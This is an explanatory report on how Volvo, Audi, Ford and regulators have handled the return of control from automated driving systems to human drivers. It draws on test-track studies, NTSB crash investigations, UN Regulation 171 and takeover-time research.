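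The paddles also made it clear who was driving. Audi's car treated a hand on the wheel as a sign that the driver wanted to drive, which left room for accidents and misunderstandings. Drivers are unlikely to pull two paddles at once by mistake, and doing so puts both hands at the wheel. But pulling the paddles, like gripping Audi's wheel, does not show that the driver has looked at the road. In its release, Volvo did not mention any check of attention or specify what happens if a frightened driver grabs the wheel and steers without touching the paddles.

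Volvo described its warning in less detail than Audi did. The countdown appeared on a display, and CarAdvice reports that the driver could watch video on the main screen while the car drove. A driver who was absorbed in a film or asleep might not notice a silent countdown. Volvo's description of the final stop also became vaguer. In 2013 the car was to leave the traffic and find a harbour, but by autumn 2015 it was to come to "a safe stop", which could mean stopping in its lane. The design may not have changed, since the later release was about the controls, but where the car stops matters a great deal if the driver never responds.

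### The liability pledge

In October 2015 Håkan Samuelsson, Volvo's chief executive, promised that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode (Korosec, 2015, *We will accept all liability when our cars are in autonomous mode*). Two days later he urged other manufacturers to do the same. "We are liable for everything the car is doing in autonomous mode", he said in Autoblog's *Can't accept autonomous liability?* (2015), whose headline states that companies unwilling to accept this should get out of the business.

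The pledge follows from Volvo's view of drivers. If people are not a dependable backup, it is unfair to blame them for failing to step in. A company that has to pay for crashes also has a strong reason to make sure the car can cope when nobody responds.

Some observers thought the promise added little. Harris, in *Why You Shouldn't Worry About Liability for Self-Driving Car Accidents*, argued that every maker of self-driving cars would have to answer for its mistakes anyway. Google and Mercedes-Benz also made similar statements within days, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Who's at fault when a self-driving car crashes?* Theirs were narrower, because they accepted responsibility if their technology was at fault, whereas Samuelsson's words covered everything the car did in autonomous mode. If Volvo meant this literally, it was giving up the argument that the driver should have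 noticed the problem and intervened.

The pledge also appears to cover the handover. Under Volvo's design the car stays in autonomous mode until the driver uses the paddles, so Volvo should be liable for the whole countdown. This is an inference from two separate announcements, and no crash ever tested it. Two years after the pledge, Audi could not yet say who would be responsible during its own 10-second handover.

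### The families get ordinary driver assistance

In 2016 Volvo built the first car for the project, an XC90 SUV, at its Torslanda plant in Gothenburg. According to Volvo Cars' *Drive Me, the world's most ambitious and advanced public autonomous driving experiment*, the plan at that point was for engineers to test the cars and then hand them to families, who could take their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals in special zones. Volvo wanted to learn how customers used the cars in daily life before putting the technology on sale around 2021. It also planned a similar trial in London and was considering bids from Chinese cities.

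Auto Express reports that the first two families received Level 2 cars instead of the planned Level 4 cars, which Volvo had postponed to 2021. It judged the Level 2 cars little more advanced than systems already on sale. Automotive Testing Technology International names the families as the Hains and the Simonovskis and adds that three more would receive cars early in 2018. The families had to keep their hands on the wheel and supervise the car at all times. Volvo would introduce more advanced versions gradually, after special training, and participants would first try them in controlled surroundings with a safety expert.

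The scale of the project had also become unclear. The plan in 2013 was for 100 self-driving cars by 2017. By the end of 2017, Auto Express reported that up to 100 families would take part by 2021, while Automotive Testing Technology International reported up to 100 people over four years. Henrik Green, then Volvo's head of research and development, still expected the company to offer customers a fully autonomous car by 2021.

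Cameras and sensors in the cars recorded how the families behaved on trips to work or the shops. Volvo could learn from this how people use driver assistance and how far they come to trust it, but not how they take back control after an hour of reading, because these cars never allowed them to read. The retreat put the families in the supervising role that Volvo had argued people perform badly, although a driver with both hands on the wheel has more to do than one who only watches.

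Volvo missed its 2021 target by a wide margin. Dagens PS' *Volvo tar hjälp av Nvidia*, a Swedish news report, attributes this to the technology being far harder to develop than the company had expected. Alwin Bakkenes, Volvo's head of software, says in the report that the whole industry had the same experience. Volvo's position made the task harder, because a car that may never rely on its driver must be able to handle every failure itself before anyone can use it. The company could keep to its principle and sell no automated system until then, or sell supervised systems in the meantime.

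### Hidden drivers and sleeping passengers

Researchers from Volvo's safety centre in Gothenburg studied handovers without a finished self-driving car by using Wizard-of-Oz tests, in which a hidden human driver stands in for the automation, as in the trial with Dutch driving assessors. This method lets researchers choose exactly when control returns to the participant, without putting anyone at risk from unfinished software. On test tracks, Volvo's researchers studied drivers supervising a system that appeared reliable, and some of these drivers crashed into an obstacle they were looking at. The researchers also compared early requests to take over with late ones.

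A project with Smart Eye, a Swedish company that makes eye-tracking systems, and the research institute RISE studied how a car should wake a driver who has fallen asleep. RISE's *How should autonomous vehicles give back control to drivers?* describes a motorway journey on which the driver may read, play chess or sleep. Audi's system would have ended automated driving if the driver's eyes stayed closed for long. Letting the driver sleep makes sense only if the car can handle any emergency alone.

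The researchers concentrated on planned handovers, when one to three minutes of automated driving remained before, for example, a motorway exit. A camera and software would judge whether the driver was talking on the phone, looking at the landscape or asleep, and the car would choose its signal accordingly. A quiet sound or a display message might be enough for a driver who was awake. For a sleeping driver, the seat might move from flat to upright and perhaps turn from soft to hard. Jonas Andersson, a senior researcher at RISE, accepted that an abrupt alarm might be necessary in a critical situation, but the team wanted the car to wake drivers pleasantly as well as safely in ordinary handovers.

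Volvo engineers built prototypes into special test vehicles, and RISE assessed how people experienced them. Cameras recorded the sessions so that researchers could discuss them with the participants afterwards. If a participant remembered a moment as pleasant but the software had classified them as irritable, the researchers could use the mismatch to correct the software.

About 30 people took part. Cristofer Englund of RISE said that the software would need 5,000 people, or preferably more, to learn the full range of expressions and behaviour, so the team also generated artificial drivers in a simulator. A trial of 30 people can test whether a moving seat is a pleasant way to wake up, but it can reveal little about the rare sleeper who does not wake, or who wakes confused and pulls out in front of a lorry. RISE gives no takeover times or measure of how well the participants drove afterwards.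 A person roused from deep sleep can remain groggy for much longer than three minutes, in which case the car's ability to stop safely would matter more than the seat.

### Ride Pilot

Volvo continued its commercial plans during these trials. Motor Finance Online reports that the company wanted autonomous cars to make up a third of its sales by the mid-2020s. Its 2018 agreement with the American chip company Nvidia set a more modest first step, which Nvidia (2018) describes as "Level 2+" assistance with a system to monitor the driver. A later agreement was more ambitious. Auto Express' *Volvo expands partnership with Nvidia for self-driving tech* reports that the next XC90 would be the first Volvo with an "eyes off" mode.

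Volvo Cars (2022) named this mode Ride Pilot in January 2022 and called it "unsupervised". According to *Volvo's Next Electric SUV Will Have Hands-Free, Eyes-Off Self-Driving Tech* (Day, 2022), it would work on highways, and owners of a new electric SUV would subscribe to it. Volvo planned to start in California once it had verified the system's safety and obtained approvals. Drivers could read, write, work or socialise.

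Day classes Ride Pilot as Level 3. If that was right, Volvo would have relied on its drivers much as Audi had, though in a wider operational design domain. The company's language on liability had also become less precise than Samuelsson's 2015 pledge. Volvo Cars promised that it "takes responsibility for the driving" while the car drove itself, but Carsales noted that the company had not said explicitly who would be legally liable in a crash, whereas Mercedes-Benz had already accepted responsibility for its own system.

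In its material for the electric EX90, Volvo Cars promised that the display would always show clearly whether the car was in manual, assisted or, in future, autonomous mode, to prevent mode confusion. The cars left the factory with a laser sensor, or lidar, on the roof, made by the American supplier Luminar, but Volvo never delivered the software to use it, and the autonomous mode never arrived.

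In November 2025 Volvo dropped the lidar sensor and ended its contract with the supplier, Luminar. Volvo said it needed to limit supply risks and that Luminar had failed to meet its obligations (Ismail, 2025, *Volvo Has Dropped Luminar and Lidar for 2026 Models*). Luminar filed for bankruptcy protection a month later. A Volvo spokesman in Norway confirmed that the company had given up developing lidar-based functions for the EX90 and ES90 (Electrek, 2026, *Volvo drops lidar for good on EX90 and ES90, pays owner compensation*). Norwegian owners received 18,000 kroner, about $1,900, and American owners a choice of packages worth roughly $1,500.

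The spokesman did not name Ride Pilot in his statement. But Volvo had designed Ride Pilot around Luminar's sensor, so abandoning every lidar-based function on the EX90 ends it, at least in the form Volvo announced. The trouble with Luminar explains why Volvo could not continue with that sensor in 2026, but it explains less well why customers whose cars already had the sensor had received no self-driving function before the contract ended.

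### What remains of the position

On 15 October 2026 Volvo and NVIDIA announced a wider partnership. Volvo will adopt Hyperion, NVIDIA's standard set of sensors and computers, and NVIDIA's driving software. Salisbury (2026), in *Volvo and NVIDIA expand partnership to advance automated driving*, describes the aim as door-to-door travel, including motorways, busy city streets and parking. According to Gnet news' *Volvo Cars et NVIDIA renforcent leur partenariat*, the companies plan to introduce "eyes-off" functions first and then "mind-off" functions, which also remove the mental effort of driving.

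The first product will offer neither. Bakkenes told Reuters that the initial features would be supervised and drivers would remain responsible, as Mannes reports in *Volvo Cars expands automated driving partnership with Nvidia*. Volvo would then gradually add more advanced abilities, including hands-free driving in cities and on highways. The technology is due before 2030, in several regions at once but not in China. Dagens PS describes the first goal as "L2++", an informal label for a Level 2 system that can handle almost a whole journey.

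Volvo has abandoned part of its earlier position. In early 2023 Ulrich described it as a company that saw no need for hands-free systems supervised by the driver, but it now plans to develop them. Competition is a likely reason, since Mannes lists Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Ford and Tesla among the companies pursuing more advanced systems, though Volvo has not explained the change. A car that drives from door to door and rarely makes a mistake puts its owner in the position Bainbridge described, with little to do except wait for a failure.

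The rest of Volvo's position is harder to judge. Volvo has not withdrawn its liability pledge, but the pledge covers only cars in autonomous mode and will not apply to the first features. If, in the later stages, "eyes-off" comes before "mind-off", drivers will for a time be allowed to look away but must keep part of their mind on the car, presumably because they may have to take back control. Audi asked the same of its drivers. Whether Volvo's version would be safer depends on how much notice the car gives and what it does when the driver fails to respond.

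Gazzetta.gr's *Volvo και Nvidia ετοιμάζουν αυτόνομη οδήγηση πριν από το 2030* reports that Samuelsson, who made the 2015 pledge and leads Volvo today, has promised that the company will never offer the system for conditions it knows to be unsafe. The article adds that the announcement does not set one level of automation for the future functions or set out any transfer of responsibility. EcoloAuto's *Volvo et NVIDIA visent la conduite automatisée de porte à porte* notes that Volvo has yet to explain how the car will ask its driver to take back control. In 2015 the company had a method for this, using two paddles and a one-minute countdown, but no car in which customers could use it.

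## The third position: keep the driver watching

The first features from Volvo's new partnership with NVIDIA and the hands-free system in Audi's Q9 are both Level 2, so the driver must keep watching the road. Neither company started from this position, but there is a good case for it, because a driver who never stops watching does not have to shift attention from an e-mail to the road.

### Why supervision looks simpler

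With a Level 2 system, the driver in the motorway queue is watching the road, has their hands on or near the wheel, and knows whether the next lane is free. When roadworks appear, the driver has already completed most of the steps in a takeover and only has to steer or brake.

The car may not give a takeover request, because spotting the roadworks is the driver's job. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, distinguish takeovers that the system prompts from those that drivers must start unprompted. A Level 2 car may prompt its driver, but it gives no warning of something it has missed, and the driver must still act.

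Responsibility is simpler as well. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the approval rules for supervised systems in countries that apply it. Governments agreed it under the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), as they did the Level 3 rules. Under the regulation, there is "no transfer in the driver's responsibility for control of the vehicle". Audi left open who is responsible during the handover, but here that question does not arise, at least on paper.

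Supervised systems can also work in far more places. Unlike the Level 3 regulation, Regulation 171 covers roads with pedestrians, cyclists and oncoming traffic. UNECE accepts that a supervised system may not recognise every condition or follow every traffic rule in every country, and relies on the driver to step in when it doesn't. When the system reaches a limit, it must withdraw its help in a way the driver can control, but it need not keep driving for 10 seconds to give someone using a phone time to take over. The maker can therefore leave out much of the backup equipment that Volvo planned for its self-driving car.

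These advantages help explain why carmakers have moved towards Level 2. Ford offers a hands-free system called BlueCruise, and Audi, Volkswagen and Volvo are all extending supervised driving. Some companies still want to go further, and Ford plans to introduce its first eyes-off system in 2028, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026). But most automated driving on sale in 2026 requires the driver to keep watching.

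### What Regulation 171 requires

Regulation 171 took effect in September 2024. Its introduction describes a version of Bainbridge's irony of automation, in which drivers trust a good system so much that some mistake it for a self-driving car. The rules are meant to prevent this.

The car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes. Under the 2024 text, if the driver takes both hands off the wheel at more than 10 km/h, the car must issue a hands-on request within 5 seconds, or within 10 if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. The sequence is faster when the driver looks away. The table gives the latest moment for each step and the distance a car covers by then at 130 km/h.

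| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must have done | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Asked the driver to look back at the road | 180 metres |
| 8 seconds | Stepped up the request, with a sound or vibration | 290 metres |
| 13 seconds | Told the driver to take over the steering immediately | 470 metres |
| 18 seconds | Begun to bring itself to a safe stop | 650 metres |

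A manufacturer may warn earlier or skip stages, but the limits are generous for a system whose safety depends on the driver's attention. A car can cover 180 metres of motorway before it has to react.

The car may treat the driver as attentive again after a 200-millisecond glance at the road, but the manufacturer must have some way of dealing with drivers who repeatedly look away for short periods. If the car has to begin an automatic stop more than once because the driver did not respond, the system must remain unavailable for the rest of the journey.

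Other rules cover failures of supervision. The car must have automatic emergency braking, which the assistance system may not switch off. Drivers cannot set the system to stay a fixed margin above the speed limit. Manufacturers must list the limits that the system cannot detect and explain to the approval authority why these are safe. They must also avoid advertising that makes the system sound more capable than it is.

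The monitoring has the same limitation as the camera in Audi's A8. UNECE states that the monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement".

Regulators are now considering how far hands-free driving should extend. The 2024 text left its sections on hands-off driving blank, and the United Nations (2025) has since notified governments of amendments. In April 2026 regulators were reviewing a proposal to let cars omit the request to hold the wheel on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an unofficial tracker of vehicle rules. A second proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would cover manoeuvres the car starts itself away from motorways and would strengthen driver monitoring. If regulators accept both, drivers will do less with their hands, and the system will depend even more on them watching the road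 and staying alert.

### Thirty minutes of near-perfect driving

Volvo researchers ran the best-known test of whether keeping the driver watching is enough. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers in total. The most relevant result comes from two of these experiments, which together had 76 drivers.

Each participant sat in a Volvo XC90 on the AstaZero track near Gothenburg and supervised what looked like a highly reliable automated system, but a safety driver in the back seat was driving. The car followed a robot-controlled XC90 for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic.

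The researchers had told participants what the system could not do. Sixteen read instructions and the other 60 attended classroom training. Both groups learned that they had to watch the road as in normal driving and intervene when necessary, for example when there was an object in the lane. If they looked away for too long or too often, the car displayed a reminder, which became more insistent if they ignored it. Thirty participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel and received reminders to do so.

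After half an hour the car came over a crest, and the participant could see an object in the lane about 206 metres, or 11 seconds, ahead. It was either a rubbish bag or an inflatable dummy of a stationary car. As the road straightened, the vehicle ahead hid the object again, then suddenly changed lane when the participant was about 60 metres, or 3 seconds, from hitting it. The participant's car did not warn them or slow down.

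Of the 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it. Victor and colleagues report that the reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and, where required, their hands on the wheel. Neither the reminders nor the instructions prevented the crashes.

Pipkorn and colleagues later analysed video of the same 76 drivers frame by frame. Their figures show which differences between drivers mattered.

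| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Could take hands off the wheel | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Met the dummy car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Met the rubbish bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| High trust in the automation | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Middling trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

Keeping hands on the wheel made no clear difference. In two matched groups of 30, drivers with their hands on the wheel typically started steering 1.3 seconds before reaching the object, and those allowed to take them off started 1.6 seconds before, a gap small enough to be chance. A rule about hands might still help in other emergencies. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a car silently drifted out of its lane, and drivers coped better if the system had demanded hands on the wheel whenever they ignored reminders to look up. Keeping hands on the wheel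 also makes it harder to use a phone.

About a third of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel, nearly half never steered, and none braked. All 55 drivers who avoided the object had their hands on the wheel and were steering at least a second before they reached it.

### Expecting the car to act

Victor and colleagues call the cause an expectation mismatch. The driver sees the obstacle and expects the car to respond to it, but the car has not detected it and the driver has to act. In their summary of interviews and questionnaires after the drive, Pipkorn and colleagues report that 95 per cent of the drivers who crashed had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had told them it might not. About three-quarters either did not realise they needed to act or realised too late.

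Pipkorn and colleagues suggest how this expectation delays people. As a driver approaches an object, its image on the eye grows faster and faster, an effect known as looming. Someone driving by hand brakes or steers when the image grows faster than expected. A driver who believes the car is about to brake expects to get closer than usual before it does, so the same growth does not yet seem wrong. By the time it does, there may be no room left to avoid the object. Drivers with high trust started steering when they were 1.1 seconds from the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for those with low trust, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h. This difference fits the explanation, but the experiment did not measure what drivers were predicting from moment to moment.

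More than half of the high-trust drivers avoided a crash. They seemed to notice that something was wrong sooner than those who crashed, but the statistical evidence for this difference was weak.

Tivesten and others from the same team therefore looked for warning signs in the half-hour before the obstacle appeared. Their algorithm used three patterns: looking at the road ahead too little, staring too fixedly at its centre, and responding slowly to reminders. The first was the most common and appeared in 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed. A car could detect all three with a camera. The researchers found the patterns in the same drivers whose crashes they were trying to explain, so the algorithm still needs to be tested on other people. It would also need to avoid warning the many drivers who look away now and then but would still have steered clear.

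Participants in the experiment knew that they were in a study, with a researcher behind them and only a soft obstacle, a bag or a balloon, in the way, so some may have taken less care than they would on a real road. They rated their trust only after the encounter, and the outcome may have affected their memory, leading those who crashed to overstate their earlier trust and those who avoided the obstacle to understate it. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat trust as associated with crashing, without claiming that it causes crashes.

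All 76 drivers were also supervising automation, so it is impossible to know how many would have hit the object if they had been driving by hand. A 2026 simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, compared the two conditions. Drivers supervising a hands-off system made their first relevant move later than manual drivers, with less time left before a collision. Most manual drivers acted before the hazard had fully developed. The comparison supports Volvo's finding that supervising drivers act late, though drivers have even less to fear in a simulator than from a balloon.

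Victor and colleagues conclude that paying attention partly means understanding that one must act, and that a driver's eyes and hands do not show whether the driver understands this. In their view, designers must either build automation that works without relying on the driver or make it unmistakable that the automation is only an assistant and that the driver must actively lead.

All six authors worked at Volvo Cars, and the first option was the company's declared policy, so readers might suspect bias. But Volvo itself must now achieve the second option with its supervised features. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that one way to do this is to make the car keep its lane less precisely. Drivers would then probably steer more and trust the system less, though carmakers are unlikely to advertise such a change.

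### Cameras and brakes as the answer

Supporters of supervised driving can reply that the XC90 was tested without the warnings and automatic braking that would protect a real driver. Pipkorn and colleagues expect that a warning would have made drivers react earlier, although they did not test one.

Emergency braking could have done even more. The constant deceleration needed to stop before a stationary obstacle is the speed divided by twice the time remaining:

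deceleration = speed ÷ (2 × time to the obstacle)

At 70 km/h (19.4 metres per second) with 3 seconds left, the car must brake at 3.2 metres per second squared to stop before the obstacle, which is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop. A car that recognised the obstacle immediately could have stopped without the driver. At 120 km/h with 3 seconds left, it must brake at 5.6 metres per second squared from the first instant. Any delay in recognising the obstacle means it must brake even harder, and in the dark the car may recognise it late or not at all.

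Every layer failed in two crashes in early 2024, each involving a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode. The National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in March 2026 in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*. In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph at night hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another hit two stationary cars at 72 mph in a roadworks zone with a 45 mph limit, killing both of their drivers. In both crashes, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered before the impact.

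In both cases the car ahead of the Ford had swerved round the obstacle moments earlier, much as in Volvo's test. Volvo's participants were looking at the object, however, whereas the San Antonio driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and was probably using her phone. The NTSB lists overreliance on the automation as a factor in both crashes, but neither is an example of a driver watching an obstacle and waiting for the car to stop.

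Driver monitoring should have caught this inattention. In San Antonio the driver kept looking away, but Ford's system restarted its timer each time he glanced at the road, so short distractions could add up without a warning. In Philadelphia the system could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight. Regulation 171 would address some of this by requiring manufacturers to guard against repeated short glances away. But a driver needs to look at a relevant area for only 200 milliseconds to count as attentive again, and a phone held up in front of the road would still be hard to detect.

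Automatic emergency braking did not help either. The NTSB found that the combination of a stationary vehicle, motorway speed and darkness was probably beyond what the Fords' systems could handle, though a new American safety standard covers such cases. If the Philadelphia car had been travelling at 45 mph, its warning and braking systems would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or make the crash less severe. Ford let drivers switch emergency braking off, use hands-free mode in roadworks, and set the cruising speed up to 20 mph above the limit. Regulation 171 does not allow a preset margin above the limit, but the NTSB found that the United States has no comparable federal guidance for Level 2 systems.

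The NTSB asked the American road safety regulator to require monitoring that keeps drivers engaged. It asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, and to make its cameras count distractions over a longer period. These recommendations treat the failures as design faults in one system. If the agency is right, better monitoring and emergency braking would prevent many such crashes, whether or not they help a driver who is watching and waiting.

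An earlier death suggests that employing someone to watch the road is a weak safeguard. In 2018 a Volvo XC90 that Uber was using to test its own self-driving system killed a pedestrian crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The test operator in the driver's seat was watching television on her phone, according to the *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*. The car was a prototype, not an ordinary Level 2 car, but Uber was paying her to monitor the road. Customers have less reason to concentrate and usually no training.

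Monitoring drivers by the force they apply to the steering wheel can cause takeovers that nobody wanted. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, users of Tesla's supervised systems said they had been forced out of automated mode because they forgot to nudge the wheel. Another user found it hard to show the car that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching the system off.

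### What drivers do on real roads

Crash investigations examine only the worst outcomes. To study ordinary takeovers, Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 clips of Level 2 systems switching off on public roads for *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026). The clips come from 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models, and each covers the 10 seconds before and after the system switches off. About two-thirds show carmakers' own systems, and the rest show openpilot, driving software that owners install themselves.

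The researchers checked the clips by hand and excluded those in which the driver wanted to turn, change lane or stop at a red light, which left 6,206 takeovers. In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers where the driver braked or steered, the driver began doing so before the system disengaged.

This shows that drivers started many of these takeovers themselves, which seems encouraging, but it does not show that they foresaw the danger. The typical lead was only 0.08 seconds. Pressing the brake switches many systems off, so the pedal will naturally move slightly before the system's status changes.

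Wang and Zhou's other main finding sounds worse than it is. They measured time to collision, the time until two vehicles would meet if neither changed speed:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next 5 seconds than it had in the previous 5. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

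An invented example shows why this need not mean that the driver made things worse. Suppose the gap is 40 metres and is closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 4 seconds. The driver then brakes, which cuts the closing speed by 2 metres per second every second. This is enough to avoid a crash, because the gap stops shrinking at 15 metres. But after one second the gap is 31 metres, the closing speed is 8 metres per second, and the time to collision has dropped to 3.9 seconds. It starts to recover only after that.

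Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 clips that their screening had marked as safety-critical, and 323 of these showed the car rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead. In 40 per cent of those 323 clips, the time to collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover. In about 30 per cent, the vehicle ahead was visible on video but was missing, late or wrong in the recorded signals. The recordings cannot show which part of the system was at fault, but a driver who waited for the car to respond to such a vehicle might have taken over too late.

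Wang and Zhou also fitted a formula to how people braked after taking over. In it, braking increases with looming (the closing speed divided by the gap) and is stronger at high speed. They then used the formula to estimate how a person might have driven in the seconds before the takeover, while the system was in charge. When the car let the vehicle ahead loom larger than the formula predicted, drivers were more likely to take over. Each extra 0.01 per second of looming raised the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second by about 20 per cent. The measure improves prediction only slightly, but the pattern is what one would expect from good supervisors, who step in when the car brakes later than they would. The drivers who crashed in Volvo's test seem to have waited instead of stepping in.

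The data cannot show how common such waiting is, because a driver who never intervenes produces no takeover. In Volvo's test, nearly half of the people who crashed never steered. Some of the drives also come from volunteers who record their own journeys with openpilot equipment and are probably more interested in how the system works than the average buyer.

Crash statistics are incomplete and hard to interpret. Ford's data link does not transmit events such as an airbag going off, so the company can be slow to learn that one of its cars has crashed with BlueCruise on. Manufacturers also differ in how they find out about crashes and how many they report, and the NTSB concludes that the American regulator's database probably misses part of the problem. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* compares press reports from 2015 to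 2025. Distraction contributed to 28.7 per cent of crashes involving cars with low-level automation and 9.8 per cent of those involving other vehicles. Speeding and tiredness were also more common in the crashes involving automated cars. These figures are consistent with overreliance, but reporters may be more likely to mention distraction when a car has driver assistance, and people who buy such cars may drive differently anyway.

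### Reversing the roles

Banks, Eriksson and colleagues think the largest problem in how vehicle automation divides work between driver and car is that hands-free drivers are asked to keep monitoring. Their on-road study, *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, has an author from Jaguar Land Rover.

A simulator study by de Winter and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tried the opposite arrangement with some of its 91 participants. The person drives while a camera tracks their eyes, and the automation takes control only when it detects distraction. The car does not announce when this backup is active, so that drivers are less tempted to rely on it. Drivers stay in practice, and the car does the monitoring, which people find hard. But drivers lose most of the comfort that sells Level 2 systems, and the camera has to recognise distraction reliably, whereas Ford's could not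 tell whether a driver was looking at a phone or at the road behind it.

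## How much time drivers need

Audi planned to give its drivers about 10 seconds' notice and Volvo planned a minute, while a driver who supervises the car may get none. If people reliably took back control within a known time, a carmaker could add a margin to set the notice period, then build a car that recognises its limits early enough to give that notice. Researchers have tried to measure this time in a growing number of experiments since about 2010, mostly with volunteers in driving simulators, but the averages they report range from under one second to almost twenty.

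### What lengthens a takeover

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured the time from the takeover request, or from the critical event if the car gave no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Some of these times therefore end before the driver has steered or braked.

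Most of the studies tested people under several conditions, such as reading or watching the road, and reported an average time for each. Zhang and colleagues collected 520 of these averages, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

The shortest and longest times come from very different tasks. In one of the quickest experiments, which measured how fast people can react, participants took 0.87 seconds to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. In the slowest, participants took almost 20 seconds, but they had no need to hurry because they were given a 60-second countdown, as in Volvo's 2015 design.

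To find out what makes the difference, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study, where most other things stayed equal.

| Condition | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget instead of a shorter one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| A task on a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and doing nothing else | 1.19 seconds slower |
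| No takeover request, compared with one | 0.58 seconds slower |
| Other traffic nearby, compared with none | 0.49 seconds slower |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free, compared with no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
| A second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second quicker |
| A request the driver could see coming | 0.54 seconds quicker |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and foreseeable requests each come from five or fewer studies, as does the finding that drivers took back control about 1.4 seconds sooner after a sound or vibration than after a light alone.

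Drivers need far more time to take over when they are holding a device than when they are only looking at one. Earlier work by the same group found that drivers need longer to move their arms from a task to the wheel than to notice and understand the request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices if a request may be urgent, and that a mounted display might be safer. This supports Audi's decision to confine drivers to the car's own screens.

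Many of the published averages include the effect of practice, because in 92 of the 129 studies the same people took part in several conditions and so made repeat attempts. A customer might get the first real request to take over after weeks of uneventful driving, with no recent attempt to learn from.

Age made no consistent difference to how quickly drivers took over, even between people around 20 and people around 70. Older drivers react more slowly in simple tests, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may compensate by taking over promptly even when they don't have to, or by getting less absorbed in other tasks.

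With other conditions held equal, the statistical model gives an average takeover time of 1.62 seconds at Level 2 and 2.15 seconds at Level 3 and above. Watching the road therefore saves about half a second on average. A car travels 18 metres in that time at 130 km/h, which could decide whether it hits something, but the saving is small given that drivers can't look away. However, the comparison covers only drivers who responded, and the advantage of supervision may be that drivers already know more about the traffic when they act.

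### Test drivers are quicker

Road data seem more reassuring. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers at four manufacturers, which Favarò and others had compiled for an earlier study. This is less than half the average Zhang and colleagues found.

The four manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. An unweighted average of the four would be at least 1.40 seconds, so the 1.14-second average must give more weight to the manufacturers with more takeovers. If it is weighted by number of takeovers, the slowest manufacturer accounted for at most about one in seven of them.

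Liang and colleagues treat the gap as a sign that times in real cars can differ from times in simulators, but the drivers differed as well. Those in the real cars were testing prototypes, so their job was to watch the road, expect mistakes and step in, with no e-mail to put away first. They resemble unusually good supervisors of a Level 2 system more than customers using a Level 3 system as its maker intends. Even for professionals, the average doesn't show the bad cases, such as the Uber operator in Tempe.

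The 1.14-second figure is a useful indication of what an alert, trained person can do, but a designer who based a time budget on it would assume that every customer reacts like a trained employee on duty.

### Why the average misleads

An average takeover time can hide a very slow driver. Suppose nine out of ten drivers take 2 to 4 seconds to respond to a takeover request, and the tenth, who has to find somewhere to put a laptop, takes 12. The average would be under 5 seconds.

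| Drivers | Takeover time |
|---|---|
| Three | 2 seconds |
| Two | 2.5 seconds |
| Three | 3 seconds |
| One | 4 seconds |
| One | 12 seconds |

The ten drivers take an average of 3.6 seconds to regain control. A time budget of 7 seconds is almost twice that and is more than enough for nine of them, but the tenth needs 12 seconds.

The distribution of takeover times has a long tail on the slow side, because drivers need at least a fraction of a second to respond but there is no upper limit on how long they can take. In the 14 studies that reported both an average and a median (the time by which half the drivers had responded), the average was typically about 12 per cent higher, because a few slow drivers raised it.

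Takeover times also vary more between drivers when the average is longer. Across 397 of the conditions that Zhang and colleagues collected, the correlation between the average and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Whatever slows the typical driver therefore tends to slow the slowest drivers by more. In the experiment with the 60-second countdown, the standard deviation was 9.3 seconds, so a driver one standard deviation slower than average would have taken 29 seconds.

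Drivers who never respond make published average takeover times too low, because they have no takeover time to record. Zhang and colleagues note that some experiments had such participants and left them out of the average, although the length of the notice matters most for them.

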